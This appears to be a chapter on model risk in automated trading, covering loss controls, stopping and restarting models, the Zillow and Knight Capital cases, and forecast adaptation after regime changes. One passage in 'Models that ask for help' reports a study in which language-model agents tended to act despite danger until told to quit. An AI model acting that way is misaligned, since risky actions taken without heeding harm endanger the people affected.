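A few features did follow an index of financial stress that was not among the inputs, with correlations of up to 0.79. Roy and colleagues think these features may simply reflect volatility, which the network still received. In that case, a trader could monitor volatility directly. The study also mainly examined one network, which could not predict returns, so it doesn't rule out useful regime signals in a network that can. Anyone who claims to have found such signals should test them on labels defined without the network's inputs.

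## Limiting losses and deciding when to stop the model

Part of the loss always comes before the alarm. In the invented power market, a CUSUM test takes about four days on average to detect a 10-dollar rise in the average forecast error, and the position stays open in the meantime. The firm therefore has to limit the position before anything goes wrong. If it can afford to lose L dollars, expects an alarm after T days, and thinks the price could move against it by m dollars a day, it can hold at most

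L / (m · T)

lots. For a loss of 100 dollars, a delay of four days and a rise of 7 dollars a day, that is 3.6 lots.

The weak point is m, which the firm has to guess. On 23 January 2026, the jump in gas prices would have raised the electricity price in this market by 156 dollars in one day. A position of 3.6 lots would have lost about 560 dollars.

### Comparing the controls

A position cap limits how much the model can hold. A loss limit closes the position after a set loss, and staged reduction closes it in steps. A firm can also bar the model from trading when conditions move outside the range it was trained on, hand over to a fallback (a simpler rule or a person), or stop trading altogether.

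The table shows these controls applied to the rule that sells one more lot for each dollar the price is above $31. Each control acts at the daily close. The last column uses actual gas prices up to 23 January 2026.

| Control | Loss if gas rises from $3 to $9 by $1 a day | Loss with January 2026 gas prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 735 | about 6,300 |
| Position cap of 0.7 lots | 25 | about 130 |
| Close the position after a loss of 90 dollars | 147 | about 380 |
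| Halve the position after 40 dollars, close it after 90 | 98 | about 210 |
| No trading if the model's inputs leave their training range | 735 | about 6,300 |
| No trading if the electricity price leaves its training range | 0 | under 5 |
| Fallback that forecasts yesterday's price | 245 | about 4,000 |
| Full stop at the close of the second day | 49 | about 50 |

The position cap limits losses even if no one has noticed that something is wrong. It doesn't reduce normal profits here, because the rule never held more than 0.7 lots in testing, but a tighter cap would.

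A loss limit can fail when prices jump. With the January prices, the total loss was about 380 dollars on 22 January and 6,300 a day later, so a limit of 500 dollars would have made no difference.

A rule against trading outside the training range works only if the firm applies it to the right quantity. The model's inputs are the calendar and the weather, and both stayed normal, so checking them would not have stopped the model. Checking the electricity price would have prevented almost the whole loss, but it would also have stopped the model on quiet days. For example, when gas costs 2.82 dollars, electricity costs 29.74 dollars, which is outside the training range even though the forecast is wrong by only 1.26 dollars.

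A fallback can share the main model's weakness. The fallback based on yesterday's price, for example, has the same weakness when gas prices keep rising. A fallback based on fuel cost plus 10 dollars would have lost nothing, but a firm that had thought of that formula would probably have used it in the main model.

### When stopping pays

Suppose a broken model loses 5 thousand dollars a day and a sound one earns 1 thousand. If p is the probability that the model is broken, running it for another day earns on average

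(1 − p) · 1 − p · 5 = 1 − 6p

thousand dollars, so stopping pays once p exceeds one in six. At a probability of one in four, the model is three times as likely to be sound as broken, yet running it costs an average of 500 dollars a day.

A firm can estimate p roughly from the record of a monitor's alarms. If models of this kind break every B days on average and the monitor raises a false alarm every F days, the share of alarms that are real is F / (B + F). With a break every 1,000 trading days and a false alarm every 250, one alarm in five is real, which is just enough to justify stopping. With a false alarm every 21 days, only 2% are real, and the firm should investigate while the model keeps running. Few firms have seen enough breaks to estimate B well.

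Closing a position also costs money, especially when prices are falling and buyers are scarce. Let c be the extra cost of selling now instead of T days later, in thousands of dollars. Selling now pays only if

c < T · (6p − 1)

If p is 0.3 and the market needs five days to recover, the right-hand side is 4 thousand dollars. A firm that would lose an extra 10 thousand dollars by selling at once should wait, even though p is above the one-in-six threshold for stopping. At that cost, it should sell at once only if p is above one half. If the extra cost is above 25 thousand dollars, waiting is better even if the model is certainly broken. Quant funds that sold on Thursday, August 9, 2007, the day before prices rebounded, paid this kind of extra cost.

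The firm can often immediately stop the model from opening new positions, which costs little, and sell the existing ones gradually. This helps only to the extent that the losses come from new positions.

These averages also assume that the firm can survive the wait, which would have taken more cash than most traders had on 23 January.

### Limits that deepen a shock

A limit protects one firm by making it sell, which can hurt others that hold the same thing. With normally distributed returns, a limit on 99% value at risk allows a position of

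limit / (2.33 · σ)

where σ is the daily volatility. A limit of 10 million dollars allows a position of about 215 million when σ is 2%, but only about 107 million when σ is 4%. If volatility doubles, the firm has to sell half its position even if its forecast hasn't changed. Ten such firms would sell more than a billion dollars' worth between them, which can push volatility up again.

How quickly firms sell when volatility rises depends on how many days of data they use to estimate it. Suppose volatility has been 4% for ten days after a long period at 2%. An estimate from the last 20 days is 3.2%, which allows a position of 136 million under the firm's value-at-risk limit. An estimate from the last 250 days is 2.1%, which allows 203 million, but the true value at risk of that position is almost twice the limit. The shorter window protects the firm better but forces it to sell sooner, probably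 at the same time as everyone else.

Argus Media's *Volatility limits liquidity in energy paper markets* (2026) reports that traders described this loop in crude oil, refined products, biofuels and natural gas in March 2026. Some of them would normally have slowed a sharp price move by betting against it, but tighter position limits were making that harder. The number of outstanding gasoil (diesel) futures on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) fell by 17% between the start of the Iran war and 10 March. Hedge funds and other money managers cut their net bets on rising gasoil prices by 26%. Some of them may simply have wanted less risk, so the evidence that value-at-risk limits contributed is mainly what the traders said. One trader expected trading to stay thin after the war, because the models would still be using volatile prices from that period.

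Margin requirements have a similar effect. By early April, the margin on the nearest Brent contract had more than doubled to just over $11,000, and the margin on gasoil had more than quadrupled to almost $21,000, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Trading Costs Have Surged Since Iran War Began* (2026). A trader with $1 million for margin could then hold about 90 Brent or 47 gasoil contracts, compared with more than 180 of either before the war.

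Clearing houses must raise margins when risk rises, but they can do it gradually. ICE and CME have moved their main energy contracts from the older SPAN method to value-at-risk models. ICE's model updates margins daily, so the increases on Brent and gasoil were gradual. Energy Risk's *In Iran war, VAR models ease cliff effect on Ice and CME margins* cites OpenGamma data showing smaller sudden increases at both exchanges than after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The largest one-day jump in the comparison, 105%, was at the European exchange EEX, which still used SPAN. This evidence for the newer models is only moderate, because OpenGamma sells margin services and EEX trades mostly European power and gas, whose prices may have moved differently.

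CME's model also has volatility floors, which are the lowest volatilities it can use, however calm the market has been. Floors keep margins higher in quiet times so that they rise less in a crisis. CME Group (2026) raised its floors for crude oil from 2 March, after the first trading day of the war, and expected total margin to rise by only 1% to 2%. Energy Risk's *Iran strikes a stress test for CCP margin models* reports that clearing firms warned margin increases would become more disruptive if the conflict lasted more than a few weeks. According to a news summary on Risk.net's page *Initial margin*, Asian banks closed out energy clients, and firms that had bet against jet fuel faced losses of up to 100 million dollars as margins rose by 566%.

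Multi-team hedge funds apply loss limits to people, such as the 5% and 7.5% limits described earlier. Suppose a good manager earns 5% a year on average, an unskilled one earns nothing on average, and both have an annual volatility of 5%. If returns are normal, 9% of good managers and 32% of unskilled ones hit the 5% limit within a year. If the only limit is 7.5%, 2% of good managers and 13% of unskilled ones hit it. These limits remove unskilled managers much faster than a test of their profits would, but they also remove a few good ones.

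Loss limits work less well when the whole market becomes more volatile. If volatility doubles and the good managers keep their positions and average return, 46% of them hit the 5% limit within a year. Many would hit it in the same few weeks. Hindustan Times reports that price moves in October 2026 were large enough to force such liquidations.

### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018. Through Zillow Offers, it paid owners cash, renovated the homes and resold them, so it needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead. On its November 2021 earnings call, the company said it had planned to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even (Zillow, 2021). Instead it made 5.8% on its homes in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

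In the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's forecasts. The good results encouraged managers to buy more homes. Price growth then slowed sharply, and the forecasts became too high just as purchases sped up. Zillow could lose money even while prices were rising. If a model forecasts that prices will rise by 1.5% a month for five months and they rise by only 0.5% a month, a home sells for about 5% less than predicted.

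Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Its inventory grew by more than 6,600 homes in three months, before it knew what they would sell for. A cap that tied purchases to recent sales would have slowed this growth without requiring a better forecast.

Zillow announced in mid-October 2021 that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year, but its inventory of homes was still growing in November. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of 304 million dollars on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another 240 to 265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but didn't yet own. The contracts for these homes had been part of its exposure since it signed them, and they accounted for almost half of the combined loss.

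Zillow blamed unpredictable prices and shortages of labour and materials that delayed renovations. Shareholders who sued the company also blame its managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, recounts their allegations, which are not findings. The shareholders say that Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with competitors, let purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and that Zillow caused the renovation backlog by cutting contractors' pay until many turned down work. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an earlier order in the same case, adds the claim that a new kind of automated offer removed the human pricing expert from the process.

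The size of the loss can't settle which explanation is right, because a 7% mark-up would be as large as the whole loss that Zillow expected per home. Bank of America examined more than 300 of Zillow's homes and found that Zillow had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*), but either explanation could produce that pattern. The best evidence against a cause peculiar to Zillow is that its competitor Opendoor had a nearly identical write-down per home a year later, according to *One Year Later* (2022), an industry analysis. But the housing market had changed by then, so the two companies may have failed for different reasons. A trial may still test the allegations, because on 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling that lets the shareholders sue as a group (WLF, 2026, *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*).

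Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, said on the call that the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the program anyway because it would have had to grow many times larger to be reliably profitable, and at that size a similar error could have endangered the whole company. Even a repaired model may not be worth running if it needs so much exposure that the firm couldn't survive the model's next failure. This reason for stopping is separate from the one-in-six rule.

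### Models that ask for help

A model could also choose to hand over difficult decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in 2025 that an artificial agent can learn to avoid irreparable mistakes by asking a mentor for help. The agent asks when a situation differs too much from those in which it has already learned what the mentor would do. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero.

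The proof depends on three conditions that matter for trading: the mentor is available, the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and what the agent learns in one situation holds in similar ones. If the mentor's way of deciding is too complex to learn, any agent provably either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Pure concept drift breaks the third condition without making the inputs look unfamiliar, so the agent would have no reason to ask.

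Liaw and Plaut gave a related guarantee in 2026 for agents that have no mentor but can always choose a safe action, such as doing nothing. The guarantee requires every situation to come from the same fixed distribution, so it does not cover a regime change. Doing nothing is also not safe for a trader who is already short 42 lots.

Experiments suggest that detecting an unfamiliar situation is the hard part. Trinh and colleagues tested agents on video games in 2024. In one game, a coin always lay at the right-hand wall during training, so the agents couldn't learn whether to look for the coin or the wall. When the coin moved, sophisticated methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule that had the agent ask a mentor for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it. That agrees with the evidence from share rankings, where recent results gave a better warning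 than the model's uncertainty scores. But the researchers had trained the mentor on the new conditions, and a trading firm in a new market regime may have nobody with that experience.

Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model agents tended to act even when there was danger. Telling the agents to quit if they could not rule out harm raised their safety by 0.4 points on a 0-to-3 scale and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Quitting was the right choice partly because the agents could abandon their tasks, but when a trading system quits, someone else has to manage its positions.

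### Knight Capital's missing stop procedure

On 1 August 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a US broker, started sending millions of unwanted orders because a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. Staff saw a problem within minutes, but Knight had no procedure for stopping the system, and the orders continued for 45 minutes. No trained model was at fault, but a similar delay could happen at any firm that trades automatically. This account comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

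Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too.

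Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars in long positions and 3.15 billion in short positions, together over 3,000 times the account's limit. It lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 10 million for each minute the router ran. One trading group at the firm had strategies that shut down automatically after a set loss, so Knight knew how to build such a control. Knight later paid a 12 million dollar penalty in what the SEC (2013) called the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

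### Kill switches and restarts

That rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges. They must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but in the Knight case the SEC wrote that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For futures, the CFTC proposed requiring systems that cancel orders in an emergency in 2015, but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

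EU rules are more explicit. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel all unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader sent each order. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or be in direct contact with someone who does. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

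These rules protect well against another failure like Knight's but do little to limit losses from a bad forecast. The power-price rule trades only once a day, in ordinary sizes, so it could lose $6,300 without triggering any check on mistaken or repeated orders. Cancelling its unexecuted orders would also have left it short 194 lots.

Neither set of rules specifies what evidence should justify restarting the model after a bad forecast. The trader shouldn't decide alone, because a trader whose bonus depends on profit gains more from a successful restart than they lose from a failed one. A risk manager may have the opposite bias, since people will blame them for a loss but hardly notice a missed profit. It is better to agree on the criteria before launch and have somebody outside the trading team confirm that the model meets them.

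A stopped model can still make forecasts on paper, and the firm can use them to update its estimate of p. Suppose the firm thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or broken, and will restart it once p falls to one in six. The odds that the model is sound must then rise from 1:1 to 5:1, which takes about ln 5, or 1.6 units of the information measure D from the previous section. If the model is sound, and a break would shift the average forecast error by one standard deviation, the firm needs about three days of paper forecasts. If the firm looks only at profit, and a break would lower the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0, it needs about 810 trading days, so a few profitable weeks are almost no evidence that the model is sound.

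Accurate forecasts can also mislead a firm into thinking a model is fixed. If gas falls back to 3 dollars, the model that omits gas prices will be accurate again from the first day, but it will fail in the same way the next time gas becomes expensive. Before restarting a model, the firm should be able to name the condition that failed and show either that the new version works without it or that the firm now monitors it and will stop the model when it changes. CME Clearing took the second approach in August 2020, when it went back to option models that need positive prices but kept a tested replacement.

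Paper trading can't show how the firm's own orders move the price, so the last part of the test has to use real money. The power trader could restart with a cap of 0.7 lots. With that cap, even the January 2026 price rise would have cost only about 130 dollars.

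## Adapting a model quickly after a change

When conditions change, a firm needs a model that works under the new ones, but at first it has almost no data about them. Some methods can adapt using a single new observation, while others need weeks of data. The table applies six methods to the invented power market after the gas price jumps from 3 to 9 dollars and stays there. The original model still forecasts an electricity price of 31 dollars, but the price is now 73. The errors in the table exclude random noise.

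| Method | Error with one day of new data | Error with ten days of new data | Error if gas then rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 42 | 42 | 49 |
| Add the latest error to the forecast | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Rescale prices by the last seven days | 36 | 0 | 7 |
| Shift weight to a second model that forecasts yesterday's price | 41 | 0 | 7 |
| Move the forecast by a fifth of each day's error | 34 | 5 | 12 |
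| Refit on the last 60 days | 41 | 35 | 42 |
| Refit with gas as an input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last method addresses the cause. It needs hardly any new data, but someone first has to work out that gas is the problem. The other methods are useful until then.

### Adding the latest error

An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast:

corrected forecast for tomorrow = model's forecast for tomorrow + (today's price − model's forecast for today)

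After the first expensive day the correction is 42 dollars, so the next forecast is 73, which is correct. If gas then rises to 10 dollars, electricity costs 80 and the forecast is 7 dollars too low. Each one-dollar move in gas produces another 7-dollar error, because the correction doesn't account for changes in the gas price. For a model that always forecasts 31, the corrected forecast is yesterday's price, the same as the fallback described earlier.

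Clements and Hendry (1996) studied intercept corrections in economic models that pull their forecasts towards a long-run equilibrium. After the equilibrium moves, these models keep pulling towards the old one, so their forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Clements and Hendry showed that models of changes, which have no fixed level to return to, can then do better, and that suitable intercept corrections can improve the equilibrium models.

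In calm periods, the correction makes forecasts less accurate, because part of today's error is random and the correction carries it into tomorrow's forecast. If this noise has a standard deviation of 5 dollars and is independent from day to day, the correction raises the typical forecast error from 5 dollars to 7.1.

### Rescaling prices and inputs

A change in volatility needs more than a new intercept. Sebastián, González-Guillén and Juan (2023), in *An adaptive standardisation methodology for Day-Ahead electricity price forecasting*, rescale each day's prices using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the previous seven days:

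u = (p − μ) / σ

The model forecasts the rescaled price u, and the program converts that forecast back to a price, μ + σ · u. The program rescales inputs such as expected demand in the same way. If prices start to swing twice as widely around their average, the forecasts soon do too, even though the model's coefficients have not changed.

In the power market, the model without gas always forecasts a rescaled price of about zero, so its forecast in dollars is the seven-day average. That average rises by 6 dollars a day and reaches 73 dollars after a week.

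Errors during the week in between can be worse than the average error suggests. When the window holds three expensive days and four cheap ones, the standard deviation of its prices is about 21 dollars, although the noise is still only 5. If hot weather normally raises the price by one standard deviation, the program now adds 21 dollars for a hot day instead of 5. Sebastián and colleagues acknowledge that the method misjudges the mean and the spread while its window includes days from before and after a change.

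### Shifting weight among existing models

A firm that already runs several models can move weight to whichever does best now. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, analysed rules for doing this when the best model changes from time to time. Their fixed-share rule, in a common version, updates the weights of n models in two steps after each outcome:

1. Multiply each weight by e^(−η · loss), where the loss measures that model's latest error and η sets the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
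2. Multiply each weight by 1 − α and add α/n.

The second step keeps every model's weight from falling below α/n, which matters a lot after a long calm period. Suppose one model always forecasts 31 dollars and the other repeats yesterday's price. The loss is the squared error, η is 1/50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 dollars. In calm conditions, the constant forecast has an average squared error of 25, and the repeated price has one of 50. Without the second step, the weight of the model that repeats yesterday's price would be about 10⁻⁵⁴ after 250 calm days.

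If the price of electricity then rises permanently by 10 dollars, the constant forecast has an average squared error of 125. The other model's weight grows every day but takes about 83 days to equal that of the constant forecast. With an α of 1%, the other model's weight settles at about 1.3% in the calm period, and it catches up about three days after the price rise.

Herbster and Warmuth also limit how much worse the combination can do than a choice made with hindsight. Suppose somebody divides the record into k + 1 stretches and picks the best model for each, with a total loss of L. If the loss on any single forecast is at most 1, the extra loss of the combination is at most proportional to

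k · log n + k · log(L/k)

The guarantee depends on the number of changes but not on the length of the record. Price errors have no natural maximum, so a user has to cap them before it applies. A bigger limitation is that the guarantee only compares results with the best combination, chosen in hindsight, of the models the firm already has. If all of those models omit gas, the best combination omits it too.

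Recent performance can also be a poor guide to the next few days. *Statistical electricity price forecasting*, which combined several models of power prices during the gas crisis, reports that relying on past performance sometimes led to a suboptimal combination.

### Updating the coefficients every day

A Kalman filter treats a model's coefficients as quantities that drift over time. It keeps an estimate of each one, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In the simplest case the only coefficient is the average price, θ, and the filter makes three calculations after each new price y:

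K = P / (P + σ²)

θ ← θ + K · (y − θ)

P ← (1 − K) · P + Q

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, P is the variance of the estimate, and Q is the variance of the drift the builder expects in one day. K, the gain, is the share of the latest error that the filter adds to its estimate. The forecast equals yesterday's price when K is 1 and never changes when K is 0.

Suppose σ² is 25 and Q is 1.25, so the builder expects the average price to move by about 1.1 dollars a day. The gain then settles at 0.2. After the jump in gas prices, the error shrinks by a fifth each day, from 42 dollars to 34, then 27, and is about 4.5 dollars after ten days.

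The formulas for K and P don't contain the error. An error of 42 dollars therefore gets the same gain as an error of 2, even though it is a much stronger sign that something has changed. A builder who knows about the change can account for it by raising P. Setting P to 2,500, for example, makes the next gain 0.99, which removes nearly the whole error in one day. The gain then falls to about a half and a third on the following days, so the filter roughly averages the new prices. This reset works as fast as an intercept correction, but the estimate gets less noisy as data arrive. An alarm from a monitor can trigger the same reset after the detection delay.

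### How much old data to keep

Many firms refit their models regularly on a recent window of data. When refitted on 60 days of data, the model without gas forecasts the average of the last 60 prices. Ten days after the jump, the window contains ten prices of 73 dollars and fifty of 31. Their average is 38, so the forecast is still 35 dollars too low.

A shorter window adapts faster but averages out less noise. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the trade-off for linear regressions. For a simple average, the expected squared error of the estimate is

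(v₁/v)² · δ² + 1/v

where v₁ is the number of old observations in the window, v the total number, and δ the size of the shift in standard deviations of the noise. The result is in multiples of the noise variance. The first term is the bias from the old data, and the second is the error from having few observations.

| Size of the shift, δ | 20-day average, two days after | New data only, two days after | 20-day average, ten days after | New data only, ten days after |
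|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.10 |

Two days after a shift of half a standard deviation, throwing away the old data doubles the expected squared error. After a shift of three standard deviations, keeping them makes it about 15 times as large. (Forecasting a single new observation adds 1 to every figure, for the noise in that observation.)

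The formula gives a simple rule. Keeping v₁ old observations alongside v₂ new ones reduces the expected squared error if

δ² < 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

The jump of 42 dollars is 8.4 standard deviations, so the builder should drop the old prices at once. A change in a trading strategy's average return can be much smaller relative to the noise. If the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, δ is only 0.063. By this rule, including 1,000 days of old returns improves the estimate of the new mean until about 337 trading days after the strategy stopped working. The old returns bias the estimate upwards throughout that period, but an estimate from the new returns alone would be so noisy that it would be even less accurate.

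These calculations assume that the noise stays the same size after the change. Pesaran and Timmermann show that old data are more useful if the market becomes more volatile, because the old observations are then more precise than the new ones. Old data are less useful if the market becomes calmer.

The builder also rarely knows when the change came or how big it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways round this on simulated series. For a small change, the best approach was to average forecasts from many windows of different lengths, without estimating the date. For a large change, estimating the date and dropping everything before it worked well. Using estimated dates and sizes to balance bias against noise was usually slightly worse than just dropping the old data, because the estimates were too inaccurate. In series of 100 observations with a large change after the 75th, the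 estimated date was about the 62nd on average. When nothing had changed, averaging over windows raised the squared error by only two or three per cent.

### Adding the missing variable

If the builder knows that gas is the cause, the best remedy is to add the gas price to the model and refit it. A single day with gas at 9 dollars reduces the standard error of the gas coefficient from about 5.5 to about 0.8, because the gas price has now varied enough for its effect to be visible. Old and new data are both useful, since the relation between gas and electricity is the same in both.

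The repaired model still has to extrapolate if gas rises further. After one day with gas at 9 dollars, its forecast at a gas price of 15 dollars has a standard error of about 10 dollars from uncertainty in the coefficients alone. After ten days, the standard error is about 3 dollars. Both figures assume that the relationship stays linear, which it might not if some power plants switch from gas to oil.

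*Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) simulated the European electricity system for 2020–2024 with a model that finds the cheapest way to meet demand and derives prices from the result. With fixed fuel prices, the simulated electricity prices were too high in 2020–2021 and too low in 2022–2024. When the model instead used actual daily or weekly prices for fuel and emission permits, the simulated electricity prices followed the general trend, including the large spikes of 2022. Neither version reproduced short-term swings well.

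This shows that fuel prices account for much of the change in the level of electricity prices, but the analysis was done with hindsight. A forecaster in 2021 could have used the latest gas price to predict the next day's electricity price, but would have needed a gas forecast to predict the next winter's. Adding the gas price also helps less when a model already has the previous day's electricity price as an input, and it helps mostly on days when gas prices move sharply.

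### French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown

France's lockdown in March 2020 was a severe test of adaptation, because shops and offices closed within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) compared ways of adapting a model of the kind used by their employer, the electricity company EDF. The model forecasts demand by adding up the separate effects of temperature, season, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted a separate version for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

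Their Kalman filter adjusted only the size of each effect, not its shape, so it had about ten numbers to update for each half-hour instead of the whole model. In one version, they also raised the filter's uncertainty at the start of the lockdown. Another method, fine-tuning, started from the old coefficients and adjusted them slightly to fit the newer data better. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

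| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Refitted daily, with more weight on recent days | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, told the date of the change | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
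| Weighted mixture of 12 forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The refitted version multiplies the squared error from s days ago by e^(−μs), so old data fade gradually instead of dropping out of a window.

In the first month, the Kalman filter that was given the lockdown date reduced error by 2.1 percentage points, and nearly half of that reduction came from having the date. Giving it the date was realistic because the government announces a lockdown. A trader whose model fails because other funds have changed their positions gets no announcement and has to wait for a monitor's alarm.

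Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also measured how Italian demand had changed and applied the same changes to France. This helped when there were no French data. On the first two days, the root-mean-square error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter that knew the date and 3,005 for the original model. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period forecasts that used the Italian changes were almost twice as bad as forecasts with no adaptation.

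The mixture included a model that treated every day as a Saturday, because demand in lockdown had come to look like demand on a normal Saturday. That model did poorly on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But including it cut the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it predicted too little demand while the other models predicted too much.

Obst and colleagues ran the comparison afterwards and used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would have been somewhat larger. More importantly, the comparison covers a single event, in which yesterday's demand still predicted today's well. Even so, none of the methods reduced the first month's error to its normal level of about 1.3%.

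### Electricity prices during the gas crisis

The European gas crisis changed prices far more than the lockdown changed demand. *Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023) dates the crisis from October 2021 and reports that average German day-ahead electricity prices rose from about 30 to about 200 euros per MWh, with peaks of up to 800.

Sebastián and colleagues tested their seven-day rescaling in Germany and Spain from January 2022 to May 2023, and in three markets in earlier, calmer years. They refitted the models every day and compared the rescaling with a standard transformation whose settings come from the whole training period. The table gives the linear model's average error in euros per MWh, using whichever length of training data did best.

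| Market and test period | Standard transformation | Seven-day rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022–2023 | 28.54 | 25.65 |
| Spain, 2022–2023 | 19.40 | 18.27 |
| France, 2015–2016 | 4.21 | 4.14 |
| Belgium, 2015–2016 | 6.45 | 6.84 |
| Nordic countries, 2017–2018 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

Rescaling reduced the error by 10% in Germany and 6% in Spain, but increased it by 6% in Belgium's calm market. The neural networks' errors also fell in both crisis markets, from 25.61 to 24.35 in Germany and from 19.24 to 17.67 in Spain. Their results also depended less on the choice of settings. In Spain, the errors of four networks with different settings ranged from 19.24 to 23.37 with the standard transformation, but only from 17.67 to 18.19 with rescaling.

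The results also suggest that rescaling makes old data useful again. In Germany, the linear model with the standard transformation had an error of 28.54 when fitted to the last two years but 31.13 when fitted to all the data since 2019. With rescaling, using all the data gave the lowest error. In the window formula, rescaling shrinks the shift δ, so old observations add less bias.

A firm could also combine the two methods. Averaging the forecasts of several neural networks trained on German data gave an error of 23.69 with the standard transformation and 23.91 with rescaling. Averaging both sets of forecasts reduced the error to 22.10.

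By January 2022, the models could already train on about three months of high prices, so the test leaves out the onset of the crisis, the hardest part for an adaptive method. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) covers the onset, with a test from January 2021 to January 2024. Its models became less accurate between September 2021 and January 2023, but their average absolute error was still about 18% lower than the benchmark models', and their root-mean-square error about 23% lower. The models combine linear components, neural networks and continual updating, so these figures don't show how much of the advantage came from adapting.

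### Prediction intervals that widen after misses

A firm may also want to know how wrong its model's forecasts could be. Conformal prediction estimates this from the model's past errors. For a 90% interval, it finds the size of error that 90% of past forecasts stayed within, then adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast. The method works for any model, but it assumes that new errors resemble old ones. When gas goes to 9 dollars, an interval based on calm years is roughly 31 ± 8 dollars, and the actual price of 73 dollars is far outside it every day.

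Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the interval respond to its own misses. If α is the target miss rate, the program uses a working rate α_t, which it updates after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and their γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, which narrows the interval a little.

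They proved that after T forecasts the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (T · γ)

where α₁ is the working rate at the start. This holds whatever happens to the data, including regime changes and pure concept drift, which is unusually strong. However, it concerns only the average over the whole period. With a γ of 0.005 and a starting rate of 10%, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 trading days, or four years, it allows a miss rate of up to 28%. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the limit to about 12%, but makes the width of the intervals jump around more. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one.

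The average can also be right when every interval is useless. If α_t falls below zero, the program returns an infinite interval, which covers every possible price and so can't miss. Suppose the program compares new forecasts only with 250 errors from the calm years, and every new error is about 42 dollars. The interval misses on the first 23 days. By then α_t is negative, so the program returns infinite intervals until α_t is back at zero. After that it repeats a ten-day cycle of one finite interval that misses, then nine infinite ones, so exactly 90% of the intervals in each cycle contain the price, as intended.

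The program would normally add each new error to its record. The intervals then begin to include the new price after about 12 days, compared with about 26 if the working rate had stayed at 10%. But they run from about −11 to 73 dollars, because they are still centred on 31. Adaptive conformal inference changes the width of the interval but not the forecast, so it works best with a forecast that also adapts. After an intercept correction, the errors are small again as long as gas stays at 9 dollars, so the intervals can be narrow.

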